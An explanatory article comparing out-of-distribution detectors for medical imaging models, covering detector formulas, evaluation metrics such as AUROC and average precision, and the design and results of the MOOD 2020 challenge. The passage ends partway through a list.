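# Comparative Benchmarks of Out-of-Distribution Detectors on Medical Images

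## What out-of-distribution detectors do and how benchmarks score them

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector checks the images that reach a medical imaging model, called the task model, such as a network that classifies disease or outlines an organ. Images too unlike the training images may produce unreliable results, so the detector gives each image a numerical OOD score and flags it if the score passes a threshold. Without a detector, the network returns an answer, often a confident one, for any image of the right dimensions. When Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average predicted probability was 91%. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), they also coined the name "out-of-distribution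 detection".

Researchers have since published many detectors, most of them for ordinary photographs. A comparative benchmark runs several on the same images and ranks them. Medical benchmarks do not all produce the same ranking, partly because their organisers differ in which images they count as OOD and which metric they rank by.

### A chest X-ray classifier and three unfamiliar images

Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*, trained a network to recognise ten findings in frontal chest X-rays from a public collection. They withheld the other four of the collection's fourteen labelled findings. A hospital using such a network might give it three unexpected images: a wrist X-ray, a lateral (side) chest X-ray, and a frontal chest X-ray of a patient with pneumothorax (air around the lung), one of the four withheld findings.

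In-distribution (ID) images come from the same source and population as the training images. The wrist film does not, and no answer the network can give about it makes sense. The lateral film is an example of covariate shift. It looks different because the beam comes from the side, but the ten labels still apply, since fluid around the lung is the same finding from either angle. The pneumothorax film is an example of semantic shift, because the network has no label for what it shows, even though the view, exposure and machine may match the training set exactly.

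A more formal definition treats the training data as a joint distribution of images X and labels Y. A covariate shift changes the distribution of X alone, while a semantic shift introduces a new class, which changes the distributions of both X and Y. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Hong, Yue and colleagues, 2024) starts from this definition and lists seven factors that can change between training and use: imaging modality, body area, view, image quality, acquisition protocol and pre-processing, the class of the target, and the patient cohort. The paper counts only a new target class as semantic, so a child's chest film is a covariate shift for a model trained on adults. It also argues that semantic shift has little meaning when the task is to outline an organ, since the class of a liver never changes. Semantic shift matters when the task is to outline lesions, as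 when a model trained on COVID-19 lesions receives a scan of bacterial pneumonia.

Near-OOD and far-OOD describe how closely an image resembles the training images, regardless of why it differs. The wrist film is far-OOD. The pneumothorax film is near-OOD because nearly all of it looks like a training image. The lateral view falls somewhere between the two, though exactly where is debatable.

Each kind of flagged image also calls for a different response. Hong and colleagues would reject the wrist film. A physician could label the film showing the unseen disease, and the developers could then use it to extend the model. They could also train the model on covariate-shifted images to help it generalise, since a robust model's training data should include some variety in view and quality.

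### Three vocabularies for the same images

Benchmarks rarely use these terms in the same way. Cao and colleagues sort their test images by the kind of mistake that produced them. Use-case 1 covers inputs unrelated to the task, use-case 2 covers incorrectly prepared inputs, and use-case 3 covers inputs missing from training because of selection bias, such as an unseen disease. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) takes the categories covariate-shifted ID, near-OOD and far-OOD from OpenOOD, a benchmark for ordinary photographs. The Medical Out-of-Distribution Analysis (MOOD) challenge, a competition described in *MOOD 2020* (Zimmerer, Full and colleagues, 2022), divides its anomalies by extent into global ones, which affect the whole scan, and local ones, which have a definite position within it.

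| Change in the image | Cao and colleagues | Gutbrod and colleagues (OpenMIBOOD) | Zimmerer and colleagues (MOOD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated subject, such as a wrist film sent to a chest model | Use-case 1 | Far-OOD | No whole-image category; a photograph rendered into a scan is a local anomaly |
| Same subject, different view, quality or acquisition | Use-case 2 | Covariate-shifted ID | Global (heavy blurring) or local (altered contrast in one region) |
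| Disease absent from training | Use-case 3 | Near-OOD | Global (rare conditions) or local (added tumours and lesions) |
| Different imaging modality | Use-case 1 (MRI sent to an X-ray model) | Covariate-shifted ID (T2-weighted MRI) or near-OOD (CT), for a model trained on T1-weighted MRI | No category |

The first three rows follow a mapping that Gutbrod and colleagues propose for the two older benchmarks, and they line up reasonably well, but the last row does not. If a model trained on MRI receives a CT scan of the same patient, the diagnosis has not changed, so on a strict reading this is a covariate shift. Hong and colleagues object to that reading because a chest CT slice and a low-contrast chest X-ray showing the same lung opacity would both count as covariate shifts for an X-ray classifier. The classifier may well get the X-ray right, but its output for the CT slice is meaningless.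 They therefore add a type called contextual shift for any change of modality or body area, which also covers the wrist film.

Gutbrod and colleagues keep the older labels but apply a different rule. They call a dataset near-OOD if the change of context is large enough that one would expect unreliable classification. In their brain benchmark, the task model separates people with Alzheimer's disease from cognitively normal people on T1-weighted MRI. T2-weighted MRI, which uses a different setting on the same kind of scanner, counts as covariate-shifted ID. CT scans of the same subjects count as near-OOD because CT shows calcification better and the wasting of brain tissue worse, and both matter for the diagnosis. The rule is clinically sensible, but it depends on a judgement about how reliably the task model will classify the scans, so two careful teams could categorize the same scans differently.

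Whether a change is classed as covariate shift affects how a detector is scored. A later version of OpenOOD merges covariate-shifted images with the ID set, on the view that a good model should handle them, so flagging an image from a new scanner counts as a false alarm. Gutbrod and colleagues want detectors to separate covariate-shifted images from ID images, so the same flag counts as a success. A detector that reacts strongly to image appearance can therefore rank high in one design and low in the other. It is clearer to state what changed separately from how far the new images lie from the training images. A change from MRI to CT is then a large covariate shift.

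The MOOD column also differs because the challenge has no task model, so methods that use a diagnostic network's outputs cannot be applied. Entrants receive normal scans and must find whatever departs from them. Hong and colleagues treat this way of searching for disease as anomaly detection, a separate task, and exclude it from their survey. *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation* similarly objects that a challenge without a downstream task can compare only unsupervised anomaly detectors.

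Researchers can also score a detector by whether the images it flags are the ones the task model gets wrong. *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation* tests OOD methods this way, using routine scans from 2024 and 2025 and a segmentation model already in use. If a detector flags an unfamiliar image that the model handles correctly, most benchmarks count a correct detection, but a study of failures counts a false alarm.

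### How the standard detectors compute a score

Each formula below gives a score s(x) that should rise as the image x becomes less familiar. Many papers report the same quantity with the opposite sign and call it confidence, which doesn't change how images are ranked.

Confidence-based detectors need only the output of the task model. A classifier with K classes produces K raw numbers, the logits z₁ to z_K, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

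pⱼ(x) = exp(zⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)

The baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel, maximum softmax probability, looks only at the top class:

s(x) = 1 − maxⱼ pⱼ(x)

This detector can still work with the digit classifier that was 91% confident about noise, because it only needs to rank real digits above noise, and real digits tended to receive even higher probabilities. A randomly chosen digit had a higher probability than a randomly chosen noise input about 90% of the time, which is respectable for a method that requires no extra work.

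Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, widened the gap with two adjustments and named the result ODIN. They divide every logit by a temperature T before the softmax. They also nudge each pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the top probability:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log maxⱼ pⱼ(x; T))

s(x) = 1 − maxⱼ pⱼ(x′; T)

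In one of the main ODIN experiments, T was 1,000. At that temperature the exponentials are almost linear, so the score depends on how far the top logit is above the average logit. The nudge helps because it tends to raise the top probability more for ID images than for OOD images, so it lowers the OOD scores of ID images more. For a network trained on small photographs, ODIN cut the share of OOD images that passed as normal from 34.7% to 4.3%.

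Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN's settings, T and ε, on 1,000 images held out from each OOD dataset, although they report that the choice of tuning images appears to matter little. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, object that OOD examples are usually unavailable in advance.

The energy score of Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, uses all the logits together:

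s(x) = E(x) = −T · log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The energy score reflects the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards and which training tends to raise for familiar images. If T = 1 and every logit falls by 4, the softmax probabilities stay the same, because the change cancels between numerator and denominator, but the energy rises by exactly 4. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a familiar and an unfamiliar image had top softmax probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. *TriScore*, a detector from October 2026, still includes the energy formula, but first subtracts from each logit that logit's average on ID images, because some classes receive large logits whatever the input.

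Feature-based detectors look further inside the network. Just before the logits, a classifier condenses each image into a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, its feature vector f(x). Lee and colleagues compute the mean feature vector μⱼ of every training class and one covariance matrix S that all classes share, and then measure the distance to the closest class:

s(x) = minⱼ (f(x) − μⱼ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f(x) − μⱼ)

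This is the squared Mahalanobis distance. The factor S⁻¹ makes a deviation of a given size count for more in directions where training images vary little than in directions where they vary a lot.

Several different detectors are called Mahalanobis. Lee and colleagues also slightly change the input, as ODIN does, and combine distances from many layers using weights fitted on validation images. With photographs as ID, house numbers as OOD, and a threshold that kept 95% of the photographs, the plain distance detected 54.5% of the house numbers. Changing the input raised that to 92.3%, and adding the extra layers raised it to 96.4%. Gutbrod and colleagues list the single-layer and multi-layer versions separately. Comparing "the Mahalanobis detector" across two papers therefore requires knowing which version each team ran.

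The method assumes that each class forms a Gaussian cloud in feature space. Lee and colleagues justify this by noting that Gaussian classes with a shared covariance lead to a softmax classifier. The implication does not run backwards, however, since other feature distributions can lead to the same classifier, and they say only that the features "might" be Gaussian. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test for normality on such features, and the features failed it. Their alternative makes no assumption about shape. It scales every feature vector to length one, u(x) = f(x) / ‖f(x)‖, and takes the distance to the k-th nearest training image u₍ₖ₎:

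s(x) = ‖u(x) − u₍ₖ₎‖

The nearest-neighbour detector used k = 50 for a task with ten classes and k = 200 for one with a hundred. On the ten-class task, it passed an average of 29.2% of OOD images as normal, against 37.9% for the Mahalanobis distance on the same network. But the Mahalanobis distance did better on house numbers, passing 9.2% against 28.0%, and worse on scene photographs, passing 83.5% against 47.8%. So the ranking of two feature-based detectors can depend on the OOD set, even among ordinary photographs.

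The name "nearest-neighbour" also refers to different detectors. Cao and colleagues test one that compares an image's raw pixels with those of 1,000 sampled training images, and another that learns from features labelled "in" or "out". Both differ from the detector of Sun and colleagues, which needs no OOD examples.

All the detectors so far are post-hoc: a hospital can attach them to an existing classifier without retraining it. Reconstruction-based detectors leave the task model aside and train a network of their own on normal images. In an autoencoder, an encoder h squeezes the image through a narrow code and a decoder g rebuilds it. For an image of d pixels the score is the average squared error:

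s(x) = (1/d) · ‖x − g(h(x))‖²

A network trained to reconstruct only normal images should reconstruct abnormal ones badly. Because the reconstruction error is computed at every pixel, it also maps where the anomaly is, and the method suits tasks other than classification. Small anomalies are hard to detect from the whole-image score, which averages the error over all pixels. If a lesion fills one-thousandth of the pixels, its error must be about a thousand times the normal level to double the average. Reconstruction methods also vary. Cao and colleagues vary both the type of autoencoder and the error function, and one MOOD entry measured the error between deep features of the original and reconstructed images instead of between their pixels.

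Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout measure uncertainty by asking for several predictions. An ensemble trains M networks separately. Monte Carlo dropout keeps one network and runs it M times, each time with a random selection of its units switched off. Either way the detector averages the probabilities and takes the entropy, which is largest when the average is spread evenly:

p̄ⱼ(x) = (1/M) · Σₘ pⱼ⁽ᵐ⁾(x)

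s(x) = −Σⱼ p̄ⱼ(x) · log p̄ⱼ(x)

The entropy of an averaged prediction can be the same whether the networks agree or disagree. Suppose two networks choose between two classes. If both answer 50–50, the average is 50–50. If each is certain of a different class, the average is also 50–50, so the entropy is the same. The first pattern suggests an ambiguous image, of a kind that may be common in the training set, and the second suggests an image on which the training data did not settle the answer. Some detectors therefore subtract the average entropy of the individual networks from the entropy of the averaged prediction, which leaves only the networks' disagreement. Hong and colleagues conclude more generally that uncertainty and OOD detection are different problems. A borderline ID case can be highly uncertain, and uncertainty-based methods infer unfamiliarity only indirectly.

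The remaining approach is to show the detector some outliers. In its simplest form, which Cao and colleagues call a binary classifier, a logistic regression learns weights w and an offset b that separate the features of ID images from those of example OOD images:

s(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(wᵀf(x) + b)))

Training on outliers can also change the task model itself. Liu and colleagues fine-tune their classifier with a penalty on ID images whose energy is too high and on outliers whose energy is too low. On their ten-class task, the average share of OOD images that passed as normal fell from 33.0% with the original network to 3.3%. This improvement may not carry over to every kind of unfamiliar image. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that the ideal solution of this training problem is equivalent to a binary classifier between the ID training set and the training outliers.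 Such a detector learns what separates those two sets, so how it treats any other kind of image depends on whether that kind resembles the outliers.

More detectors use outliers than the family names suggest. ODIN's settings and the extended Mahalanobis detector's layer weights are chosen using validation data that includes OOD images. Gutbrod and colleagues tune their post-hoc detectors on validation splits from the same near-OOD datasets that the test images come from. Cao and colleagues separate tuning from testing more strictly, by randomly picking some OOD datasets for tuning in each trial and testing on the others.

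In synthetic-anomaly training, a network learns to find artificial defects pasted into normal images. The network's output on a new image is the OOD score.

### From scores to a ranking

Benchmarks usually summarize each detector's thousands of scores as one number, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the true-positive rate (the share of OOD images the detector flags) against the false-positive rate (the share of ID images it wrongly flags) as the threshold varies. The area is the probability that a random OOD image scores higher than a random ID image, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A value below 0.5 means the detector tends to score OOD images as more normal than ID images. In OpenMIBOOD, for example, confidence-based detectors averaged 0.34 on one set of robotic surgery images.

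Average precision (AP) summarises a different curve. Precision is the share of flagged images that really are OOD, and recall is another name for the true-positive rate. Moving down the list of images from the highest score, with Pₙ and Rₙ the precision and recall at the n-th threshold:

AP = Σₙ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) · Pₙ

If a detector ranks five images in the order ID, OOD, OOD, ID, ID, recall rises at the second place, where precision is 1/2, and at the third, where it is 2/3. AP is therefore 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2/3, or 0.58. AUROC is the share of OOD-ID pairs in which the OOD image ranks higher, here four of six, or 0.67. Ranking an ID image first lowers AP more than AUROC. AP also has a different chance level from AUROC, equal to the share of OOD images in the test set, which is 0.4 here.

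That last property makes AP hard to compare across test sets, as a larger example shows. Suppose 100 of 2,000 images are OOD, and at some threshold a detector catches 95 of them, a true-positive rate of 95%. If it also flags 20% of the 1,900 ID images, it raises 380 false alarms. Only 95 of its 475 flags are then correct, so precision is 20%. If half of the 2,000 images were OOD instead, the same detector at the same threshold would catch 950 and raise 200 false alarms, and precision would be 83%. AUROC and the false-positive rate do not depend on the proportion of OOD images.

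In a hospital, OOD images are likely to be rarer than in either example. If only 20 of the 2,000 images were OOD, the same detector would catch 19 and raise 396 false alarms, so about one flag in 22 would be right. Benchmarks often have the opposite imbalance. The surgical part of OpenMIBOOD has 427 ID test images, while its shifted and OOD datasets average more than 25,000 each. To account for this, Gutbrod and colleagues compute AP-type areas twice, once with OOD images as the class to find and once with ID images, and report the harmonic mean of the two. The choice of class can matter a lot. When Hendrycks and Gimpel pooled their OOD sets for the digit classifier, the area was 98% with OOD images as the target, against a chance level of 80%, and 76% with ID images as the target, against a chance level of 20%. The first figure is higher, but its chance level leaves only 20 points of room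 above it, compared with 80 for the second.

Zimmerer and colleagues made AP the main measure of the MOOD challenge because they consider it more robust than AUROC when the classes are unequal in size. They also kept the ratio of normal to abnormal cases secret so that entrants could not tune their scores to it. This was a reasonable precaution, but without the ratio an outsider cannot work out what a random detector would have scored in the main ranking. For their analysis by type of anomaly, they switched to a set with equal numbers of normal and abnormal scans.

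AUROC and AP both average over thresholds, but a hospital has to choose a single threshold. Cao and colleagues report accuracy at a threshold fixed beforehand on validation images, which tests both whether the scores separate ID from OOD images and whether the threshold carries over to new kinds of OOD image. A more common metric is the false-positive rate (FPR) at a 95% true-positive rate (TPR), which is the share of ID images wrongly flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the OOD images. It is 20% in the worked example. Zimmerer and colleagues explain that a value of 0 would let physicians find 95% of the abnormal scans without opening any normal ones, while a value of 1 would mean inspecting every scan.

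How much a new detector appears to improve on an old one can depend on which of these measures is used. In the comparison that introduced the energy score, the average FPR fell from 51.0% to 33.0%. Average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, because most of the gain was in one region of the ROC curve, and the area under the precision-recall curve fell by 0.1 points.

That comparison also used the other meaning of the metric. Liang et al., Liu et al. and Sun et al. all treat ID images as the positive class. Their threshold keeps 95% of the ID images, and their "false positives" are OOD images that the detector accepts as ID. Lee et al. use the same threshold but report the complement, the share of OOD images caught. In the worked example, this threshold would allow 95 false alarms among the 1,900 ID images. If it caught 60 of the 100 OOD images, the FPR would be 40%, although the same detector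 scores 20% under the first definition.

The two versions can rank detectors differently. Suppose a second detector catches 70 of the 100 OOD images at the threshold that keeps 95% of the ID images, but has to flag half of all ID images to catch 95 of the OOD images. Its error rate is lower than the first detector's if the 95% applies to the ID images (30% against 40%), but higher if it applies to the OOD images (50% against 20%). Fixing the ID share limits false alarms, and a hospital can do it in advance with only its own normal images. Fixing the OOD share limits misses, but requires a collection of OOD images.

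Papers do not always make clear which version of the FPR metric they use. Gutbrod and colleagues treat OOD images as the positive class but define their metric as the FPR when 95% of the ID data is correctly classified. These statements contradict each other, because if OOD images were the positives, that threshold would fix the FPR at 5% for every detector. Comparing their FPR values with those of another benchmark therefore requires checking the evaluation code first.

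## The 2020 MICCAI challenge and its secret test set

The MOOD challenge avoided some of these ambiguities by running every detector on the same hidden scans and scoring them with the same code. A group at the German Cancer Research Center in Heidelberg organised the first edition in 2020 with MICCAI, a large annual conference on medical image computing. Sixty-five participants registered, 11 actively took part, and each task had eight valid entries. One entry won both tasks. The ranking below first place is less stable than it looks. All the scores are hard to interpret because the organisers never published the share of abnormal scans.

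### Normal scans for training, hidden scans for testing

Every team trained on two collections. The 800 brain MRI scains came from the Human Connectome Project and show healthy adults aged 22 to 35, all scanned on the same equipment with the same protocol. The 550 abdominal CT scans came from a colon-screening study of people aged 50 or over at 15 centres. The organisers chose scans without identified anomalies, but the abdominal scans may contain polyps, so Zimmerer and colleagues counted polyps as normal. Teams had to use the same algorithm for both body parts but could train and adjust it separately for each. The rules in the organisers' design document, *Medical Out-of-Distribution Analysis Challenge* (Zimmerer, Petersen and colleagues, 2020), allowed no other training data.

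In the image-level task, a detector gives each scan one score between 0 and 1. The test set had 688 brain scans and 599 abdominal scans. In the pixel-level task, the detector scores every pixel to show where the anomaly is. The test set for this task had 542 brain scans and 358 abdominal scans.

Most of the abnormal scans were normal ones that the organisers had altered with their own software. For the image-level task they also held back a few naturally occurring conditions, which at least two people had checked. The anomalies fall into seven categories:

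| Extent | Category | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Destructions | The whole scan becomes invalid, for example because slices are missing |
| Global | Alterations | The scan is still valid but plainly looks wrong, for example after heavy blurring |
| Global | Medical conditions | A rare condition or variation that is hard to confine to one region |
| Global | Corruptions | Slight changes, such as deformations, that only a great deal of training data would reveal |
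| Local | Images | A photograph, such as one of a gorilla, rendered into the scan |
| Local | Pathologies | An added tumour or lesion |
| Local | Corruptions | Changed contrast or shuffled pixels in one region |

The gorilla is a reference to an experiment in which at least half of the radiologists searching a lung CT for nodules did not notice a gorilla in the scan. The pixel-level task used only the local categories because a global anomaly has no specific location.

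No team saw the test scans. Each submitted its detector as a Docker container, a package with the program and everything it needs to run, and the organisers ran it. A detector had ten minutes per scan. If it crashed or returned nothing, the scan received a score of 0, meaning normal. Teams could submit up to ten times, but only the last submission counted. The only feedback they received was the result on four toy cases per body part, three scans with a sphere of random intensity placed inside and one normal scan. Because both source collections are public, the organisers also cropped, resampled and shifted the intensities of all the scans in a way they kept secret.

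### Why the organisers made their own anomalies

Zimmerer and colleagues argue that testing detectors on patients with a known disease, the more obvious design, would invite cheating. A team that knew the test contained brain tumours could train an ordinary tumour-segmentation network on annotated scans from elsewhere and beat the real anomaly detectors. The rules would forbid this, but a team that did it anyway could win with a detector that might miss everything except tumours. Honest developers would also be affected, since earlier studies had found that anomaly detectors tend to overfit when their designers know what the test anomalies are like.

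Another problem with collecting diseased scans from a different hospital than the normal ones is that a detector can separate the two by scanner or protocol without finding any disease. Altering scans from the training source avoids this. It also gives exact ground truth for the pixel-level task, because the software records which pixels it changed. The organisers can also produce many test cases and vary one property, such as the anomaly's size, while holding the rest fixed.

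These are good reasons, but only some of them require artificial anomalies. Keeping the anomalies secret protects against tuning, and a secret mixture of real diseases would protect just as well. Artificial anomalies are needed to get exact pixel labels, many examples, and control over size and contrast. Even then, the labels are exact only for what the software inserted. The organisers acknowledge that a training scan might contain an unnoticed abnormality, such as an abnormal kidney, which detectors would then learn as normal.

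They also claim that testing on a broad set of artificial anomalies indicates general performance better than testing on a few common diseases, since in practice nobody knows the anomaly in advance. That depends on whether the artificial anomalies resemble the ones hospitals encounter, and later retests on real scans cast doubt on the resemblance.

### The eight entries

The winning entry, FPI, trains a network on synthetic anomalies. *Detecting Outliers with Foreign Patch Interpolation* (Tan, Hou and colleagues, 2020) describes how the network learns to find patches blended in from another person's scan.

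Canon Medical Research Europe's entry averages the error of a denoising autoencoder, a reconstruction-based method, with the output of a segmentation network trained to outline artificial anomalies. The image-level score is the mean over all pixels.

Naval Marimont and Tarroni (2020), in *Anomaly detection through latent space restoration using vector-quantized variational autoencoders*, compress each slice into a small grid of codes from a fixed dictionary. For the brain the grid is 20 by 20 and the dictionary has 128 entries. A second network estimates the probability p(zᵢ) of each code from the codes before it and the position of the slice. The image-level score adds up the improbable codes and ignores the rest:

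s(x) = Σᵢ −log p(zᵢ), over the codes with −log p(zᵢ) > λ

They set λ to 7. The score is a density computed from the network's internal codes, so it is closest to the feature-based family, although it measures probability instead of distance. At pixel level, the entry is reconstruction-based. It replaces improbable codes with new samples, decodes the result into a "restored" image, and compares 15 such restorations with the original. They added the restoration step because their autoencoder was good enough to reproduce anomalies too, so its reconstruction error alone was a poor score.

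Three other entries are reconstruction-based:

- **Nina Tuluptceva** used a method from *Anomaly Detection in Medical Imaging with Deep Perceptual Autoencoders* (2020), which compares deep features of the original and reconstructed images. The entry trained one model along each of the three axes of the scan and averaged them.
- **NUDT** trained a network to fill in masked parts of the image, with an edge map as additional input, and discarded detected objects smaller than 100 voxels (3D pixels).
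- **Victor Saase** used a linear method, related to *Simple statistical methods for unsupervised brain anomaly detection on MRI are competitive* (2020). It aligns a brain with a standard template, projects it onto the space that the normal brains span, and scores what is left over.

Two teams, A1 and A2, chose to remain anonymous and gave no description, so nobody outside the challenge can assign them to a family.

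### The ranking

The table gives the average precision (AP) of each entry.

| Entry | Family | Image-level rank | Brain | Abdomen | Pixel-level rank | Brain | Abdomen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPI | Synthetic-anomaly training | 1 | 0.962 | 0.874 | 1 | 0.449 | 0.394 |
| Naval Marimont and Tarroni | Density of internal codes; reconstruction for pixels | 2 | 0.873 | 0.874 | 3 | 0.273 | 0.217 |
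| Canon | Reconstruction and synthetic-anomaly training | 3 | 0.845 | 0.871 | 2 | 0.416 | 0.288 |
| NUDT | Reconstruction | 4 | 0.792 | 0.876 | 5 | 0.201 | 0.239 |
| Nina Tuluptceva | Reconstruction | 5 | 0.840 | 0.861 | 3 | 0.211 | 0.221 |
| A1 | Unknown | 6 | 0.831 | 0.780 | 7 | 0.160 | 0.072 |
| Victor Saase | Reconstruction (linear) | 7 | 0.800 | 0.770 | 6 | 0.204 | 0.014 |
| A2 | Unknown | 7 | 0.634 | 0.816 | 8 | 0.002 | 0.014 |

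FPI has a large lead on brain scans at image level, but none on abdominal scans. NUDT scored highest there, at 0.876, despite coming fourth overall and seventh of eight on brain scans. FPI shares second place on abdominal scans, where the top five entries are within 0.015 of each other.

The organisers ranked the teams on each body part separately, then chose the overall order with the smallest total distance from both rankings. In this case it matches the order of the average ranks. NUDT placed first and seventh, an average of 4, while Nina Tuluptceva placed fourth and fifth, an average of 4.5. NUDT therefore finished ahead, even though its mean AP is lower (0.834 against 0.851). If NUDT's abdominal score had been 0.873 instead of 0.876, its average rank would have been 5 and it would have finished behind.

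*Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) warns that a minor difference in a metric can improve a rank without mattering for the application. A gap of 0.002 on 599 scans could easily reverse with a different sample. In the design document, the organisers planned to test the ranking's stability by bootstrapping, which means recomputing it on random resamples of the test cases. However, the published tables give no confidence intervals, so the abdominal top five are best treated as tied at image level.

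The table is weak evidence for ranking the families, because each has only a few entries and the teams differed in much besides the family they chose. The two entries that trained on artificial anomalies took first and second place at pixel level, and first and third at image level. Zimmerer and colleagues suggest that these entries may have benefited because their training anomalies happened to resemble the test anomalies, though they add that the same methods did well on natural anomalies.

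Outside the challenge, Tan and colleagues trained FPI on normal CT slices from DeepLesion, a collection of scans with real lesions, and compared it with several reconstruction-based detectors, including their own version of the restoration idea. FPI had the highest AUROC for telling slices with lesions from normal slices, at 0.648, against 0.469 for restoration and 0.501 for the best of the others. Its advantage over these detectors therefore extended to real lesions, although 0.648 is a modest score. The ranking of method families also varies between benchmarks. *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging* (Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers, 2025), a much later brain MRI benchmark, found that reconstruction-based methods, especially ones inspired by diffusion models, were the best at outlining lesions.

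### What an AP of 0.87 means without the share of anomalies

The chance level of AP equals the share of abnormal scans in each test set, which is undisclosed. The organisers write in the design document that they can control the class balance and keep it at "1/2 to 2/3", which presumably refers to the share of abnormal scans. Chance would then be between 0.50 and 0.67, so A2's brain score of 0.634 could be better or worse than chance.

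A raw AP can be misleading when most of the scans are abnormal. Tan and colleagues built a test set from the MOOD training scans, and three-quarters of its scans were abnormal. One of their baseline detectors reached an AP of 0.77 on the brain, which looks respectable next to the scores in the challenge table, but its AUROC was 0.51, barely better than guessing.

The secrecy does little harm to comparisons within one test set, because every entry has the same chance level, but it makes scores harder to compare across test sets. FPI's AP falls from 0.962 on the brain to 0.874 on the abdomen. If the share of positives differed between the two sets, that difference may explain part of the drop or make it look smaller than it is.

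The chance level matters even more when comparing the two tasks. Anomalies fill only a tiny part of a scan, so chance is close to zero at the pixel level. FPI's pixel-level scores of 0.449 and 0.394 are therefore better than they look beside its image-level scores. Even a detector that ranks every abnormal pixel last has an AP of about half the share of abnormal pixels. A2 scored 0.002 on the brain, so abnormal pixels can hardly have made up more than half a percent of that test set. An AP of 0.449 is therefore roughly a hundred times chance or better, but it still means that a map of suspicious pixels contains many false alarms, many omissions, or both.

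The choice of AP is itself open to question. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, show that the organisers' reason for preferring it to AUROC, a common belief about unequal classes, is wrong as a general rule. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which AP approximates. Write π for the share of abnormal cases, and F(t) for the share of all cases that score above a threshold t. If t is the score of a randomly chosen abnormal case, then on average:

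AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) · E[FPR(t) / F(t)]

For a random detector FPR(t) equals F(t), so the second formula gives π, the chance level. Apart from the constant, the formulas differ only in the division by F(t). At a high threshold few cases score above t, so F(t) is small and false alarms there lower AUPRC more. AUPRC therefore rises most when a detector corrects errors near the top of its list, whereas AUROC rises by the same amount whenever two misordered neighbouring cases are swapped. McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric should depend on the use. When a miss is much worse than a false alarm, a metric should give more weight to errors among the low scores, and AP does the opposite. This is a drawback for a safety check meant to let few unfamiliar scans through.

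A detector with a high AP can still raise many false alarms, as a made-up example shows. Suppose half the scans are abnormal, and a detector ranks 60% of them above every normal scan because they have obvious faults, such as missing slices. It ranks the other 40% at random among the normal scans. Its AP is about 0.86, close to the top five abdominal scores, but to catch 95% of the abnormal scans it must also flag 87.5% of the normal ones.

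*Metrics reloaded* (2022), by a consortium of 73 researchers, recommends that benchmarks use several complementary metrics. The MOOD organisers ranked submissions by AP alone, but their further analysis includes the false-positive rate and shows much the same pattern as the example.

### Which anomalies the detectors found

For this analysis, Zimmerer and colleagues took the median score of all entries on their balanced test set, which held a fixed number of scans from each subcategory. Median image-level AP was higher for the global categories than for the local ones on both body parts, and the same was true of almost all subcategories. The organisers also sorted some subcategories by how difficult they seemed to people, and the detectors generally did worse on those that seemed harder.

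The FPR at 95% TPR measures the share of normal scans that a physician who opens only flagged scans would still have to inspect. For some global destructions and corruptions, the best detector found 95% of the abnormal scans without flagging any normal ones. The organisers report that for most categories, especially the local and medical ones, detectors could not halve the number of scans to inspect.

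How bad that is depends on how common abnormal scans are. If half of all scans are abnormal, catching 95% of them means opening 47.5% of all scans even with no false positives, so halving the work requires an FPR of 5% or less. An FPR of 50% would save only about a quarter of the work. But in a hospital with few abnormal scans, an FPR of 50% would nearly halve the number of scans to open. One abnormal scan in twenty would still go unopened, and the organisers do not say whether that is acceptable.

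The easy categories are also the least useful medically, because they mostly imitate failed scans and damaged files that a trained physician would readily notice. A detector could still be useful as an automatic check when nobody views the image before it reaches the task model, but a simpler check might also work. Because the entries' performance varied so much across anomaly types, the organisers did not recommend any of them for general clinical use.

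To test the effects of size and contrast, the organisers placed an artificial object at a fixed position in a scan and changed one property at a time. As its radius grew, up to 80 pixels in the brain and 160 in the abdomen, most entries detected it better. When they varied its brightness from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, the best entries did well at both extremes and badly in the middle, where the object resembles ordinary tissue. Most entries detected very bright objects better than very dark ones, probably because the background of a scan is also black.

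That pattern suggests that some detectors may simply look for unusual brightness. Naval Marimont and Tarroni noticed that their method often missed anomalies of near-normal intensity, and they blamed its pixel-level score, which is a difference in intensity. *Challenging Current Semi-supervised Anomaly Segmentation Methods for Brain MRI* (Meissen, Kaissis and Rueckert, 2022) showed that thresholding the brightness of one type of MRI outlined tumours and multiple sclerosis lesions better than several learned detectors did. Zimmerer and colleagues reply that they do not think every method relies on brightness, and they name FPI in particular. Their reply is plausible because FPI's score is not a difference in intensity, but a win on their test set does not show whether the other entries rely on brightness.

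At pixel level the gap between body parts was wide. On the brain, entries beat a constant guess in most subcategories. On the abdomen they clearly did so in only a few, mostly corruptions. The organisers offer several explanations:

- Most teams developed their method on brain scans and then extended it to the abdomen.
- The brain scans show young, healthy people on one scanner, in roughly matching positions. The abdominal scans show older people with varied anatomy from many sites.
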